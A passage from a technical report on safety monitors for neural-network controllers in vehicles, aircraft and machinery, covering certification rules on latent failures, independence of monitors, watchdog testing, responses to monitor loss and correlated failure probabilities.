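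NASA's best-practice document *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) similarly lists detecting failures on board, carrying out autonomous recoveries and activating the abort system among the safety-critical functions of a crewed spacecraft's electronics. It states that "the loss or incorrect performance of any of these functions can be catastrophic".

A monitor that almost never has to act might seem to need less reliability. The FAA's figures for fires in cargo compartments show where this reasoning leads. Such a fire breaks out about 3.5 times in 100 million flight hours. If every uncontrolled fire destroyed the aircraft, the fire protection could be out of action for almost 3 per cent of the time and the calculation would still come out at one catastrophe in a billion flight hours:

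3.5 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.028 ≈ 10⁻⁹

The FAA does not let a manufacturer use the rarity of fires to justify poor fire protection. If a protection system has no backup, any single failure that disables it must meet the criteria for a major failure. Such a failure may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the system needs development assurance to match.

### The 2024 rule on hidden failures

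The FAA calls a silent (latent) failure *significant* if it would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition when combined with one or more specific failures or events. A monitor that fails silently usually fits this definition, because the controller's next dangerous mistake can then lead to such a condition.

Under ASTM's (2024) safety assessment standard for small aircraft, a failure is latent until the crew or maintenance staff know about it. If a monitor detects its own fault and writes an error code to a file, the failure is therefore still latent until one of them reads the file.

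Until 26 September 2024, US regulations did not stop manufacturers from certifying an airliner even if a hidden failure could leave it one further failure away from disaster. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed this with a new rule. European regulators had adopted similar criteria in January 2020.

Section 25.1309(b)(4) now requires manufacturers to eliminate each significant latent failure as far as practical. If they cannot, they must minimize the time it stays hidden, called the exposure time. The FAA accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time is at most 1/1000, or in which the failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight. If neither is practical, the manufacturer must still minimize the exposure time.

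Section 25.1309(b)(5) adds stricter conditions for catastrophes that need only two failures, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

- further fault tolerance, such as an additional monitor, is impractical;
- once any one hidden failure has occurred, the remaining failures that could complete the catastrophe are "remote", which the FAA interprets as about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less in total;
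- the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of at most 1/1000.

The general limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic condition still applies. If the hidden failure and the remaining failure were both at their maximum allowed values, the combined rate would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times too high, so at least one has to be lower. If the hidden failure has a probability of 1/1000, the remaining failure can have a rate of at most about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

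An example in the FAA's guidance shows why the separate limits matter. A part fails silently 4 times in a million hours, and maintenance staff check it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is broken by the end of that interval is about 4/1000. A catastrophe also requires a second failure, which is so rare that both occur together only about once in a billion flights. The design still breaks the rule, because 4/1000 is above the limit. Checking the part every 250 hours would reduce the probability to 1/1000.

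In another part of the example, the hidden failure has a probability of only 1 in 100,000, well within its limit. But either of two active failures could combine with it to cause the catastrophe, and their total rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour exceeds the limit on the remaining risk, however often maintenance staff check the hidden part.

The imagined delivery vehicle would fail for the same reason. Its neural network creates one demand per 1,000 hours, and its monitor fails silently once per 100,000 hours. Treating each demand as an active failure that could kill several people, the comparison looks like this:

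| Condition | Limit | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hidden monitor failure | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² if engineers test it every 1,000 hours, 10⁻³ if every 100 hours |
| Accident rate once the monitor has failed | About 10⁻⁵ per hour | 10⁻³ per hour |

More frequent tests fix only the first problem. The developers would also need a network that makes dangerous mistakes a hundred times less often. They could then meet the overall limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing the monitor every 10 hours, which gives a hidden-failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

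The comparison is loose, because the FAA treats design errors separately from breakdowns and would not accept a neural network's measured error rate in place of development assurance. But it shows that the rule limits how much safety credit a manufacturer can take for one monitor that might fail silently, so an airliner has to be reasonably safe without that monitor.

A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, and the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. If a controller and its monitor rely on the same sensor, their failures may therefore count as one. The FAA also warns about less obvious cases. For example, an intermittent short circuit in the wire carrying the monitored signal could corrupt the signal in a way that the monitor does not detect.

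### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 also sets targets for latent hardware faults. A fault is latent if it can cause harm only together with another fault, and if neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects it within a set time. A driverless vehicle has no driver to notice the fault, so its own checks must detect it.

The *latent-fault metric* measures how well the design avoids such faults. Engineers first set aside the faults that could lead to harm directly. The metric is the share of the remaining failure rate that does not come from latent faults. The standard's reference targets are:

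| Level | Latent-fault metric | Single-point fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | At least 60% | At least 90% |
| ASIL C | At least 80% | At least 97% |
| ASIL D | At least 90% | At least 99% |

The *single-point fault metric* is the share of the total failure rate that comes from faults that do not lead directly to harm. If a fleet's braking electronics, including the monitor's, suffer 1,000 hardware faults, the ASIL D targets allow at most 10 to lead directly to harm and at most 99 of the other 990 to stay latent.

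Because these are shares of the failure rate, they do not limit how long a fault stays hidden or how often the vehicle needs the monitor. They also cover only random hardware faults, and a monitor with perfect electronics can still fail to recognize a child lying on the ground. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise from such limitations when nothing has broken. It calls for developers to search for the situations that trigger these dangers and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

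### Industrial machinery

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and many other standards build on it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. The numerical target depends on how often the equipment needs protection. If that is no more than once a year, engineers calculate the average probability that the protection fails on demand. If it is more often, they calculate the protection's rate of dangerous failures per hour.

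| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The choice of column can change the result. If engineers test the delivery vehicle's monitor every 1,000 hours, its average probability of failing on demand is 5 × 10⁻³, within the range for SIL 2. But a vehicle that drives 2,000 hours a year places about two demands a year on its monitor, so the hourly column applies. The monitor's rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is just too high even for SIL 1.

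Automatic tests can improve this figure by detecting dangerous failures of the monitor itself. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of the dangerous failure rate that these tests detect, which differs from the share of demands that the monitor averts. IEC 61508 calls coverage of 60 per cent low, 90 per cent medium and 99 per cent high. If tests detect 99 per cent of the monitor's dangerous failures and the vehicle then stops safely, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the range for SIL 2. A SIL 2 claim also depends on the system's structure and how carefully its developers built it.

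When a frequently needed protection has no backup, IEC 61508 lets engineers count the failures its self-test detects only if the test and the response together are fast enough to prevent harm, or if the test runs at least 100 times as often as demands occur. To meet the second condition with one demand per 1,000 hours, the delivery vehicle's monitor would have to test itself at least every 10 hours.

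ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, defines a design called Category 2, in which a single channel performs the safety function and separate equipment must test that channel. On a factory robot, the channel might be a monitor that reads a light beam and stops the arm when somebody reaches in. The test equipment checks that this monitor still works.

Tests must run when the machine starts and before any hazardous movement, and also during operation if the risk assessment calls for it. Under the standard's simplified calculation, they must run at least 100 times as often as demands occur, or run at the moment of the demand and fast enough to prevent harm. The test equipment's average time to a dangerous failure must also be more than half that of the channel it tests. If the channel lasts 40 years on average, the test equipment must last more than 20.

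When the test finds a fault, the required response depends on the performance level, which runs from a to e, with e the strictest. Category 2 can reach at most level d, at which the test equipment must bring the machine to a safe state and keep it there until somebody repairs the fault. At lower levels, a warning may be enough if a safe state is impractical.

### Rockets

A flight safety system ends a rocket's flight, for example by shutting down its engines or breaking it up, if the rocket threatens people on the ground. US launch rules require the system to be more reliable if a failure of the rocket could cause more casualties. Regulators estimate the average number of casualties that each kind of failure would cause if it happened. If this number exceeds 0.01 in a significant part of the flight, the operator needs a "highly reliable" system under 14 CFR 450.145. If it is between 0.001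 and 0.01, the operator may use what the guidance reproduced by FR Tracker calls a "reduced reliability" system under section 450.143.

A highly reliable system must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. The part on board the rocket and any part on the ground or in space must each meet this figure. If the system needs both parts to work and their failures are independent, two parts that only just meet the requirement have a combined reliability of about 0.998. An older rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 417.309*, set the same figure for flight termination systems and the equipment that sends their commands.

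Demonstrating a reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take 2,995 tests without a failure, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. Destroying that many rockets is not feasible, so the rule requires design work, analysis and testing of the system commensurate with that reliability. The figure also does not guarantee that the rocket breaks up in time, as Starship's first full test flight showed in April 2023.

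Section 450.143 sets no such number but requires the operator to design the system so that no credible fault can increase the risk to the public beyond that of normal operation, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation*. Operators and regulators must then agree on which faults are credible.

### Laws and standards for AI and autonomous machines

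Newer rules for autonomous machines rely less on numbers. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a *safety component* as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. An AI system that serves as a safety component counts as high-risk if the product is a kind listed in the Act and needs an independent safety assessment under other EU law. The provider's duties then include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but sets no failure rate. As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in such products.

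A monitor's purpose fits the definition, but the Act applies only if the monitor is an AI system. A program that compares a distance with a fixed threshold is probably not one, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The delivery vehicle's simple monitor would then fall outside the Act, while a monitor that uses a neural network to recognize pedestrians could fall within it. Cars and aircraft are mostly outside these duties in any case, since they have their own EU safety laws.

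The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires some autonomous mobile machines to have a *supervisory function* that lets a person receive information and alerts from a distance. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. If the function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate, even if it is otherwise working perfectly. The function supports a human supervisor and does not replace an automatic monitor that has to react within a fraction of a second.

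The same regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. A manufacturer therefore cannot approve a self-learning monitor without that assessment.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and now in at least its third edition. Developers must write a safety case and answer a long list of prompts about hazards, faults and maintenance. The standard does not prescribe a monitor or a failure rate, but developers who rely on a monitor in their safety case must justify their claims about it with evidence, including evidence of what happens when the monitor fails. They must also track measurements from service that would show if those claims stopped being true.

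The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for machine learning in aviation. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for and whether its outputs stay within acceptable bounds. EASA published more detailed proposals for comment in November 2025. Manufacturers still have to meet the ordinary rules on aircraft failures, so the limits on hidden failures would also apply to a learned monitor.

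### The requirements compared

The numerical targets mostly concern equipment failures. To address the risk that a monitor works as built but does not recognize a danger, regulators rely on development assurance, tests or a safety case. The regimes also differ in how directly they require the operator to respond when monitoring is lost.

| Regime | What counts as loss | Target | Required response |
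|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | An operating condition that lacks a capable monitor or a suitable recovery function | Assurance level from the safety assessment | Develop the missing part or rule out operation in that condition |
| FAA rules for airliners | Loss of function or malfunction, including loss of a warning | For catastrophic pairs: hidden failures at most 1/1000, remaining failures about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, each catastrophe about 10⁻⁹ | Eliminate hidden failures or shorten them, and inform the crew of unsafe conditions |
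| ISO 26262 | A hardware fault that nothing detects and the driver does not notice in time | Latent-fault metric of 60%, 80% or 90% for ASIL B, C or D | Detect the fault in time and move to a safe state or warn the driver |
| IEC 61508 | A dangerous failure of the safety function | Failure probability or hourly rate for the chosen SIL | Reach a safe state, or repair the fault within the time the safety calculation assumes |
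| ISO 13849-1, Category 2 | A fault that disables the safety function between tests | Usually at least 100 tests per demand | Safe state, or sometimes a warning at lower levels |
| 14 CFR 450.145 | Failure of the flight safety system to work when needed | 0.999 reliability at 95% confidence | Use a system that meets the target in every phase of flight that requires one |
| EU AI Act | Failure of an AI safety component | No number | Manage the risk, with backups where appropriate |
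| EU Machinery Regulation | Inactive supervisory function | No number | The machine must not operate |
| UL 4600 | Anything that undermines a claim in the safety case | Set by the developers and justified in the safety case | Correct the product or the safety case |

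## How is the monitor kept independent, tested and backed up?

A monitor is of little use if it fails together with the controller, for example when low sun blinds both the network's camera and the monitor's sensor. A single event or flaw that disables the controller and the monitor is a *common-cause failure*, and it can start in anything they share.

### What a controller and its monitor may share

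| Shared element | How it could disable both | Separate arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Low sun blinds the camera that both use | The monitor has its own laser scanner |
| Computer | The network uses up the processing time that the monitor needs | The monitor runs on its own computer |
| Power | The battery voltage drops and both computers restart | The monitor has its own supply and a circuit that checks the voltage |
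| Software | Both use a library that miscalculates distances | The monitor uses different, simpler code |
| Development team | The same engineers forget that a ladder can stick out of a van | Other engineers write the monitor's requirements separately |

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend giving the monitor a different type of input data and running it on a different computer system. A second camera of the same kind helps if the first one breaks, but sun glare can blind both. They calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90 per cent of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1 per cent. But five cameras facing the sun could all miss the same van, and the majority vote would then miss it too. Where some dependence is unavoidable, Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to justify it and lower their confidence accordingly.

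A low supply voltage can be worse than a complete power failure, because a computer may keep running and miscalculate. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), a summary of the car industry's rules for engine electronics, therefore requires the engine's shutdown paths to keep working when a faulty power supply's voltage drifts.

Shared requirements are harder to notice than shared hardware. Hübener, Luckner and Weber, in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*, explain that modern airliners typically run their flight control software on two computing channels and compare the outputs. Different programmers write the software for each channel, so the comparison catches coding errors and hardware faults. But both channels implement the same requirements, so if a requirement is wrong, both calculate the same wrong command and the comparison doesn't detect the error.

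Engineers reason about independence by dividing a system into *fault-containment regions*, parts whose faults do not spread to other parts. In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević use three regions for an automated car. One contains the controller, another the monitor's own perception, and the third a small checker that compares the controller's planned path with the space the monitor classifies as free. Their safety argument assumes that only one region fails at a time, and a common-cause failure would break that assumption.

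### Checking data before the monitor relies on them

A completely separate monitor would need its own version of every sensor and map. In practice, designers often let the monitor use some *unassured data*, which come from components not developed to its assurance level. In ASTM's standard, the input manager has to check these data before the monitor uses them.

The delivery vehicle's input manager can easily reject a negative distance or a message more than 0.1 seconds old. Checking how a value changes is harder. At 10 metres per second, with a reading every 0.05 seconds, the distance to a parked van should shrink by half a metre per reading. If it drops by 8 metres between readings, the sensor may be faulty, or a child may have stepped into the road. If it stays constant, the sensor may have frozen, or the object may be a car travelling at the same speed. The input manager needs another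 measurement to distinguish these cases, and it should not discard the shorter distance until it has one.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method that compares each sensor's output with a prediction from a model of the surroundings. If one sensor differs from its prediction, that sensor is probably wrong. If all the forward-facing cameras differ from their predictions, the sun may be dazzling them. If most sensors differ, the surroundings have probably changed, perhaps because a new object has appeared, and the system has to update its model.

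The system can also adapt its behavior to the quality of its data. *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, by Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, describes a monitor called a safety kernel that the KARYON research project developed for cooperating vehicles. The kernel keeps a validity value for sensor data. In one example, a vehicle may follow another at a short distance only while this value is above 70. Otherwise it must keep a longer distance, which the designers have shown to be safe even with poorer data.

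Another option is to use unassured data only to make the monitor more cautious. Suppose the monitor's scanner measures 15 metres to the van and the network's camera software estimates 12. If the monitor always uses the smaller number, a wrong camera estimate can cause an unnecessary stop but can't delay a necessary one.

### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Giving the monitor its own sensors creates a new problem, because something has to interpret their readings. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a monitor should be *verifiable*, *tolerant* and *sensitive*. A verifiable monitor is simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively. A tolerant one intervenes only when the controller's action would be dangerous. A sensitive one prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions.

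They argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can have any two of these properties but apparently not all three. Their example is a monitor that uses a laser scanner in falling snow. If it brakes only when at least 10 per cent of the laser points come from nearby objects, it can miss a motorcycle that reflects fewer than that. With a much lower threshold, it would brake for snowflakes on an empty road. A program that filters out the snow would solve both problems, but then somebody has to verify the filter. If the monitor uses cameras, the filter will probably be a neural network.

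Existing systems fit this pattern. Automatic emergency braking may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it is not fully sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception software, which is too complex to verify. Simplex has the same problem because its trusted and untrusted controllers depend on the same interpretation of the sensor data.

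Jackson and colleagues support their claim with examples but do not prove it. Designers can weaken the dilemma by restricting where and how fast the vehicle drives. The verified obstacle detection that Bansal and colleagues used has a short range, but it is enough for a car that stays below a set speed. An airport robot that stops whenever it snows annoys its operators but does not endanger anyone behind it. The dilemma is most serious for a fast vehicle that has to keep driving in bad weather.

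### Letting the controller supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose that the controller do the difficult interpretation and give the monitor evidence it can check, called a *certificate*. The certificate contains the proposed action, such as continuing straight ahead, and sensor readings that support it. The sensor cryptographically signs each reading, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but cannot invent any.

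Every laser reading shows that nothing blocked the line between the scanner and the point where the light was reflected. In snow, the controller discards the points it attributes to snowflakes and submits the rest. The monitor then makes three checks:

- Every submitted point is at least one stopping distance away.
- The points reach all four edges of a rectangle that represents the lane ahead.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are below a maximum size.

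Checking a certificate is much easier than producing one, as with Sha's sorting program. If the certificate passes, no object both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked at least one of the required lines. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards the branch's points, the pattern has a hole and the monitor rejects the certificate.

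The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti was ahead and rejected them when the team made the controller ignore the cables. These demonstrations do not give an error rate.

The team proved the monitor's 32 lines of code correct by hand. The controller software that produced the certificate had 2,162 lines, all but 98 of them in two general-purpose libraries. The design therefore saved verification work mostly because the team didn't have to verify those libraries, which a conventional monitor with its own snow filter would have depended on.

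The controller and monitor share a scanner, and a signature shows where a reading came from but not whether it is correct. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own sensor, with the controller telling it only where to look. The certificate also describes only size and shape, so a paper bag and a falling rock can leave identical holes. A tall, thin post or a cable stretched across the road could fit between the points.

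Whether the monitor lets the car keep driving now also depends on the controller. If a bug prevents the controller from assembling a good certificate, the car stops even on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues consider stopping reasonable when the car's software has failed, but admit it is a problem when stopping is itself risky. Their method also requires a controller that can justify its actions. The imagined delivery vehicle's network turns camera images directly into steering and speed commands, so its developers would have to write separate software to produce the evidence for a certificate.

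Mehmed and colleagues also reduce false interventions through cooperation, but in their design information flows from the monitor to the controller. Their monitor perceives objects less precisely than the controller does, so it may overestimate the size of a parked van and reject a safe path past it. To prevent this, the monitor sends the controller its map of free space, and the controller plans a path through the area that both consider free. A faulty map from the monitor can make this area too small, but it cannot add space that the controller considers blocked.

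Mehmed and colleagues proved on an abstract model that a working monitor then never rejects a path from a working controller. The proof assumes that the two maps always leave room for a shared path, but there might be none if the street is narrow and the monitor is coarse. They also leave out the opposite error, in which the monitor accepts a dangerous path.

### Independent monitors for flight control laws

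An EASA-funded project tested how well independent monitors could detect errors in flight control laws, the calculations that turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the rudder and other control surfaces. Liebherr-Aerospace's *Flight control laws and air data monitors* (2024) summarizes the two-year project, which used the Technical University of Berlin's simulation of a regional jet. The monitor was meant to catch errors in the shared requirements, so it needed requirements of its own. It also had to be much simpler than the control laws and detect only catastrophic failures.

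The team designed 24 monitoring functions of four kinds:

| Kind of check | Functions | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 5 | The aircraft banks too steeply |
| Behaviour | 10 | The pilot moves the stick more than halfway to one side, but the aircraft rolls at less than 3.4 degrees per second |
| Command | 6 | The overspeed protection is active, but its commands would make the aircraft go faster |
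| Comparison | 3 | The elevator command differs too much from the one a simpler control law would give |

The team found no documented accident or incident caused directly by an error in a control law's development. They therefore simulated effects that such errors might have, like a rudder command that runs to its limit or a protection that activates when it should not. They used 26 of these faults in 857 tests. In another 1,348 tests, the control laws had no faults, but the aircraft flew through gusts and turbulence or made abrupt manoeuvres.

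Hübener and colleagues report that the full set of functions detected 17 of the 26 faults in every test. The results for some of the others were much worse:

| Simulated fault | Share of tests in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| Elevator command freezes | 92% |
| Aileron command freezes | 80% |
| Angle-of-attack protection activates wrongly | 75% (74.5% before rounding) |
| High-speed protection activates wrongly | 67% |
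| Pitch protection activates wrongly | 38% |

A command that runs to its limit soon puts the aircraft into an extreme position, which is easy to detect. When the pitch protection activates wrongly, the aircraft keeps flying normally but no longer responds to the pilot pushing or pulling the stick. The aircraft stays within its limits, so the monitor can detect the fault only by comparing the aircraft's motion with the pilot's stick input.

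Liebherr-Aerospace aimed for 100 per cent detection but accepted 75 per cent at this stage because it assumed small adjustments would close the gap. Detection rates for three faults fell below 75 per cent, one of them narrowly. The team attributes the worst result to its simulated pilot, which never moved the stick far enough to trigger the relevant check. A real pilot would probably pull harder when the aircraft did not respond, but the team did not test this.

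Only one function, a check that the nose moves in the direction the pilot commands, detected the pitch protection fault, but it also gave false alarms in 15.5 per cent of the tests under normal conditions. Both publications leave it out of their final recommended set, so a monitor using that set would have missed this fault in every test.

Seven of the 24 functions never gave a false alarm, and most of the others did so only in severe gusts or abrupt manoeuvres. One function triggers when the aircraft rolls without a command from the pilot, which a strong gust can cause. It gave a false alarm in 22 per cent of the tests with the most severe gusts. An aircraft meets such a gust about once in 70,000 flight hours, so the function would give one false alarm in roughly 320,000 hours. That is within the limit of one in 100,000 hours that the project accepted for its feasibility study, but it misses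 the design goal of one in 10 million. The complete monitor triggers when any function does, so it would give false alarms more often than a single function.

The team also tried making some functions wait briefly to confirm a problem before triggering. This reduced false alarms. However, these functions work only within the normal range of flight, and most faults pushed the aircraft out of that range before the wait ended. Hübener and colleagues suggest adding a function that recognizes severe gusts, which would be one more component to verify.

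The project assumed that all the monitor's inputs were correct and that the simpler backup control law had no errors. It did not examine whether adding the monitor would make an aircraft safer overall. The results show that simple, independent checks can detect many serious control errors in simulation, but that preventing false alarms in rough air is difficult.

### Detecting that the monitor has stopped working

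An independent monitor can still break. If it stops sending its regular message, or *heartbeat*, the delivery vehicle's switch detects the gap. A single missing heartbeat might only mean that the data connection was busy, so the KARYON kernel declares a component late only after a set number of failures in a row. If heartbeats were due every 50 milliseconds and the switch reacted only after three were missing, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel 1.5 metres in that time.

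A *watchdog* is a separate timer that a program must reset regularly. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the computer or cuts its power. But a program may keep resetting the timer after the part of it that compares distances has stopped. *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2025), from the car industry's software standards body AUTOSAR, therefore also covers checks that programs run on time and carry out their steps in the right order.

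A watchdog can also test a monitor by sending it questions. *Method and arrangement for the mutual monitoring of control units*, a patent, describes control units with three levels of software. One level does the normal work, another monitors it, and the third checks the monitoring program. One control unit sends another a question, which the receiving unit must answer using its monitoring program. In the delivery vehicle, the question might be a speed of 10 metres per second, and the correct answer would be a trigger distance of 13.5 metres. If the next question is 5 metres per second, the answer must be 4.5 metres, so a monitor that has frozen on its last answer fails the check.

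This shows that the calculation works but leaves the sensor and brakes untested. Engineers can test more of the system by injecting a violation, for example by feeding the monitor recorded readings of an obstacle and checking that it commands braking. If they do this while the vehicle is driving, the monitor briefly can't detect real obstacles, and the switch must keep the test command from reaching the brakes, so the last part of the path goes untested.

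The best time to test the brakes is before the vehicle sets off. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* requires a test of the redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle. If the delivery vehicle starts once a day and drives for ten hours, testing once per driving cycle gives the ten-hour interval that sharply reduced accidents in the earlier calculation.

Recorded readings also cannot reveal a bracket that blocks the sensor's view to the left. To check for such blockages, the depot needs real targets on the left, on the right and straight ahead, and the monitor must detect each one before the vehicle may leave. This does not test whether the monitor recognizes a child lying on the ground, unless a target resembles one.

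### Where the chain of monitors ends

If a monitor needs a second monitor to check it, the second seems to need a third. Designers end this chain by making each additional layer simpler than the one it checks. Casimiro and colleagues add a small hardware observer to the KARYON kernel. The observer monitors the processor's data connections from outside, so it neither slows the kernel nor depends on its software.

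The observer consists mostly of counters. When the kernel starts a round of checks, one counter starts at the time allowed and counts down with every clock tick. If it reaches zero before the kernel has finished, the observer reports a violation. Another counter starts at the largest number of messages the kernel is designed to receive in one round and goes down by one with each message. If it falls below zero, the kernel has received more messages than its design allows.

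These counters detect a kernel that is late or overloaded, but not one that finishes on time with the wrong result. Casimiro and colleagues measured how fast the kernel ran but did not report how many faults the observer caught. The kernel took about 6 milliseconds to check 100 safety rules on the reprogrammable chip that could hold the observer, and less than 0.3 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that could not support the observer.

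The chain therefore ends at something the designers must trust. Mehmed and colleagues assume that their final checker sends nothing when it fails, so the car switches to a backup system. Jackson and colleagues trust the sensors and actuators, and the EASA project trusted the simpler control law. These assumptions are easier to justify than trust in a neural network, but the safety case must still include the risk that they are false.

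Casimiro and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee an adequate response when the observer finds that the kernel has broken its own design assumptions, because designers generally did not foresee the situation. A vehicle on land or at sea may be able to stop safely, but a space probe landing on a planet probably has no useful response.

### Responding to a lost monitor

Detecting the loss is useful only if the system then does something about it. The designers of the delivery vehicle could choose among these responses or combine them:

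| Response | In the delivery vehicle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw permission to act | The motor has power only while the monitor renews its permission every 0.1 seconds | The vehicle may roll on unless something also applies the brakes |
| Stop | A separate routine brakes to a standstill | The vehicle may stop in a dangerous place |
| Restrict operation | The vehicle drives slowly, using a short-range backup sensor | The backup sensor covers fewer dangers |
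| Hand over to a person | A remote operator takes control | The operator needs time to understand the situation |
| Continue on a redundant monitor | The vehicle finishes its trip with a second monitor | The second monitor may have the same flaw |

If the motor can run only while the monitor keeps renewing its permission, the monitor does not have to signal its own failure. When it crashes or loses power, the permission expires and the motor switches off. This does not protect against a frozen monitor that keeps renewing the permission, so each renewal should depend on a correct response to the watchdog's latest challenge.

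If the monitor fails, the vehicle usually does not need to brake hard, because the failure does not mean the network is about to make a mistake. Gentle braking at 2.5 m/s² stops the vehicle from 10 metres per second in 4 seconds. With one demand per 1,000 hours, the chance of a demand in those 4 seconds is about 1 in 900,000, so an emergency stop could add more risk than it removes. This calculation does not hold if sunlight has disabled the monitor and is also blinding the network's camera.

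Designers can reuse the formula for the trigger distance to restrict operation. If the backup sensor reaches only 5 metres, the vehicle can drive at up to about 5.3 metres per second (19 km/h) and still stop in time. That speed may be enough to leave a level crossing or reach a parking space.

If a remote operator takes ten seconds to respond, the vehicle will travel another 100 metres at its original speed, so it has to slow down before it hands over control. A driver on board can respond sooner, but Jackson and colleagues warn that people become less attentive when they watch a system that rarely needs intervention.

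A redundant monitor gives the vehicle more time after the first one fails. If the vehicle drives for half an hour without any monitor, it has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident. If a second monitor with the same failure rate takes over, the chance that it fails during that half-hour is about 1 in 200,000, and an accident would then also require a demand. The second figure assumes that the second monitor was working when it took over and that whatever disabled the first does not affect it. Driving on the second monitor should still have a time limit, because that monitor has no backup.

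### When the system cannot stop

An aircraft has to keep flying after it loses its monitor, so its designers need a response that works until it lands. The aircraft could continue on a second monitor or switch to a simpler control law that engineers have verified well enough to use without a monitor. In the EASA project, this simpler law was also the recovery function for a detected error. However, such laws may lack the normal law's protections, for example against flying too slowly or too steeply.

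A false alarm is more serious in an aircraft than in a slow ground vehicle. If a faulty heartbeat signal stops the delivery vehicle in a quiet street, the parcels arrive late, but if a false alarm switches an airliner to its simpler control law in a severe gust, the pilots lose some of its protections when they may need them most. Liebherr-Aerospace treats such false alarms as a reduction in safety and argues that a real design should aim for none.

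Hübener and colleagues suggest that on a crewed aircraft, the monitor could warn the pilots and let them decide whether to switch, because they know whether they have just flown into a gust or made an abrupt manoeuvre. During the first Moon landing, Apollo 11's computer repeatedly reported that it was overloaded, and the crew chose to continue and landed. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to make that judgement, so Hübener and colleagues conclude that its monitor must switch automatically.

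## How much safety can a monitor be shown to add?

The accident rates calculated earlier for the delivery vehicle assumed that the monitor's failures and the network's mistakes are independent. If they were, developers could measure how often the network makes a dangerous mistake and multiply that by how often the monitor misses an obstacle, which looks much easier than measuring the accident rate directly. The answer can be badly wrong if the two are not independent.

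### Why the two probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Some situations are hard for both the controller and the monitor. Suppose the delivery vehicle meets a million obstacles, 1 per cent of them in low sun, which affects both the network's camera and the monitor's sensor. The network and the monitor each miss one obstacle in 10,000 in ordinary light and one in ten in low sun. Within each kind of light, a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely.

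| Light | Obstacles | Network misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 99 | 99 | 0.01 |
| Low sun | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,099 | 1,099 | 100 |

The network and the monitor each miss about 0.11 per cent of obstacles. Multiplying these figures predicts 1.2 collisions, but there are 100.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula, which comes from earlier research on programs that back each other up:

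P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the average probabilities that the controller and the monitor fail. θ_A and θ_B are their probabilities of failing in a particular situation, and the covariance, Cov, measures whether θ_A and θ_B rise and fall together. In the example, the product is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the covariance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, so it accounts for nearly all the collisions.

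The covariance can also be negative, if the monitor does best where the network does worst. Multiplying would then overstate the risk. Designers hope for a negative covariance when they give the monitor a different kind of sensor, but they rarely know the actual value. Littlewood and Rushby expect it to be positive in general, because experiments have shown that separately written programs do not fail independently.

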